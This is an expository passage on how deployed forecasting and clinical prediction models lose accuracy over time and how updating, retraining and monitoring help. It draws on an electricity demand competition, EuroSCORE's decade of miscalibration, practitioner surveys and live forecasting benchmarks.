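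De Vilmarest and Goude (2021) describe the winning method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*. They fitted four types of model to data from before 2020, updated them with Kalman filters in several ways, and averaged the forecasts with weights based on recent accuracy. For the neural network, the filter updated only the last layer. The table gives the mean absolute error in MW over the 30 days. They also corrected every version, including the fixed ones, using its own recent errors.

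| Base model | Fixed | Filter with one jump in March 2020 | Filter with steady movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 22.8 | 14.4 | 11.2 |
| GAM | 22.7 | 28.4 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 16.7 | 35.4 | 12.4 |
| Autoregression on past demand | 14.6 | 27.9 | 14.3 |

The version with one jump lets the coefficients change once, on 1 March 2020, and assumes they stay constant afterwards. A similar filter had done well in France, where the test began right after the jump. Here it made three of the four models worse than not updating them, probably because it gave the lockdown weeks of spring 2020 as much weight as the previous month. The best way to update therefore depended on how long ago the change had happened.

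Random forests retrained every day on the whole record had an error of 15.0 MW, hardly better than the benchmark. Only about a quarter of that record came after the first lockdown.

Ordinary differences between months make the benefit of updating hard to measure. The fixed autoregression had an error of 27.0 MW in January and February 2020, before the pandemic, and 14.6 MW in the competition, so the competition month was probably much easier to forecast. If the linear model's error had fallen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 19.9 MW to about 11 MW. The fixed linear model had an error of 22.8 MW and the updated one 11.2 MW, which suggests that updating recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This is a crude estimate, since the pandemic may have affected the autoregression too.

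The winners, De Vilmarest and Goude, kept making manual changes to their method during the competition, at one point switching to the single model that had done best over the previous week. Their final error was 10.84 MW, and they calculate that it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept the first version.

Florian Ziel, who came third, also used a weighted combination of many models, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021). All the teams used data from recent days to update or retrain their models, so the leaderboard can show which teams did this best but not how much updating helped. Farrokhabadi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the teams in second to fifth place. They add that the models had trained on many months of pandemic data, and that nobody knows whether the methods would cope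 with a different shock or a different city.

### Hospital models tracked for a decade

Hospitals provide longer records than utilities, although their models predict patient outcomes rather than future values of a series. EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, has one of the best-documented declines. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6%. By 2011, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%.

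These four numbers are enough to separate the two kinds of change. EuroSCORE was a fixed formula, so its average prediction could rise only if the recorded inputs changed. If the relation between those inputs and death had stayed the same, the death rate should also have risen by about a third, to roughly 5.6%. The actual rate was half that, so the relation must also have changed, most likely because care improved.

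Some of the change in the inputs may have come from how hospitals recorded risk factors. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real cases in which a new way of measuring the inputs made predictions less accurate.

In 2001, EuroSCORE was already overestimating deaths after heart surgery, and the overestimate grew for a decade. Its developers published a refitted version, EuroSCORE II, in 2012. By contrast, the developers of QRISK, which predicts heart disease, now update it every year with recent data.

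A model can also get worse without any change in the measure its operators watch. Researchers fitted several models of kidney injury to 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance to 2012. The models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed about the same, with an AUC near 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. If every estimate becomes 20% too high, the patients' order stays the same, and so does the AUC.

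*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found the same split in a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested on records from the next six years. Its AUC improved from 0.860 in training to 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Performance fell mostly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892.

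*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that researchers in New York built for COVID-19 patients. The models monitored their own calibration, meaning the match between predicted and actual survival rates. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the mismatch passed a threshold. The updated models stayed calibrated through several waves and always did better than their original versions. Treatment, patients and survival were all changing quickly at the time, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a calmer period.

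A deployed model can cause some of the drift in hospital records. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes this point about T-MACS, a heart-attack predictor in use. Extra care for patients with high scores, for example, can make those scores look too high. Telling this effect from a change in the disease or its treatment requires data from similar hospitals that don't use the model, and long hospital records rarely include such a comparison group.

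The published cases are also a selected group. EuroSCORE is the example of decline in three of the papers above, and researchers have less to write about when a model stays accurate for ten years. These cases show that large declines happen, but they are weak evidence of how often.

### Monitoring and retraining in practice

In a Bank of England survey of 32 UK banks in August 2020, more than a third said that the COVID-19 pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring than one-off validation provides.

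For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed models. Their retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific procedure for choosing one. One team started a new training run as soon as the last one finished, every three or four hours. Another retrained every day because a single daily job was simple to run.

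Most of these engineers were not worried about slow drift, since frequent retraining handled it. They had more trouble with faulty data, such as missing values, misplaced table headers, and records that arrived late from one region. An alarm about changed inputs may therefore point to a broken data feed, and retraining on the broken data would make the model worse.

Engineers often complained that outcomes arrived late. One in finance waited at least two weeks for them and sometimes never got them. Another described a bug in which the team ignored the feedback delay during training, the same mistake that inflated results in the early online forecasting benchmarks.

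The engineers also described alarm fatigue. Teams often set an alert on every input and output column, which increases false alarms, as testing thousands of product series does. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Teams responded by ignoring or silencing alerts, so they can miss a real drop in accuracy.

In a larger and more recent survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) questioned 91 practitioners. Of these, 77% monitored their systems, 47% with automated tools and 19% by hand, while 9% relied on user feedback. Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and at least three days for about 40%. Three days of bad forecasts could be expensive for a day-ahead demand forecaster.

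About 75% of those who monitored had run into problems with a system in use, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring probably doesn't cause problems, so the most likely explanation is that people who don't monitor miss some of them. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. That is compatible with the 77%, because a person who monitors one important model may not monitor their others.

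Neither the interviews nor the survey used a random sample. Shankar and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online groups for machine-learning engineers, and 35% of the survey's respondents lived in Pakistan. Few of the systems made forecasts. People may remember dramatic failures better than slow ones.

In *An overview of concept drift applications*, Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama wrote that they knew of no fully automated adaptive learning system in operation. Automation has advanced since then. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a pipeline for grid planning that checks new data, retrains the model, measures its recent errors and can redeploy it when performance falls. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) proposes a retraining rule for a delivery platform that forecasts demand in 32 areas.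 A statistical test on the forecasts triggers retraining, mainly to save the time of scarce and expensive engineers.

There is little evidence that such systems work. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of those 78 evaluated the method or tool in live use, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 had no formal evaluation. Many of the industry sources come from companies that sell monitoring tools, and these companies have little reason to publish failures.

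US and European regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but don't specify how, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, and many health systems lack the staff and equipment to do it.

### Forecasts recorded before the outcome exists

Since late 2025, several projects have begun to score forecasts that models issue before the outcome is known, which rules out leakage from the test period. *TS-Arena* (2025) has scored forecasts of 186 energy series in more than 5,000 rounds. *Impermanent* (2026) scores forecasts of activity on the software site GitHub, such as the number of code changes.

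*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) has published errors for five pretrained forecasters on ten data streams, including air quality, river data and the price of bitcoin. No model had the lowest error on more than three streams. TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 each led on three, while Toto 1.0 had the highest error on all ten. The project also measures how stable each model's error is from one data release to the next, which could eventually reveal a gradual decline in accuracy.

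Testing a model on data from after its release is a weaker safeguard, because the researchers can already see the outcomes when they choose their methods. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) separates tests on past data from live forecasts. It first uses past hours to compare pretrained models with existing forecasters of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic price zones. A scheduled job also issues a new 96-hour forecast each day, a few hours after midnight, when most of the hours it covers are still in the future.

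These projects mostly compare different pretrained models, so they don't measure what updating adds. Measuring that would require running two copies of the same forecaster on the same new inputs and updating only one. Some companies could already do this through "shadow" deployment, which Shankar and colleagues describe as having a new model make live predictions that users never see, while engineers compare its errors with those of the model in use. The comparison is fair for a city's electricity demand, which hardly responds to the forecast, but it fails for a recommendation system because users can't react to suggestions they never receive.
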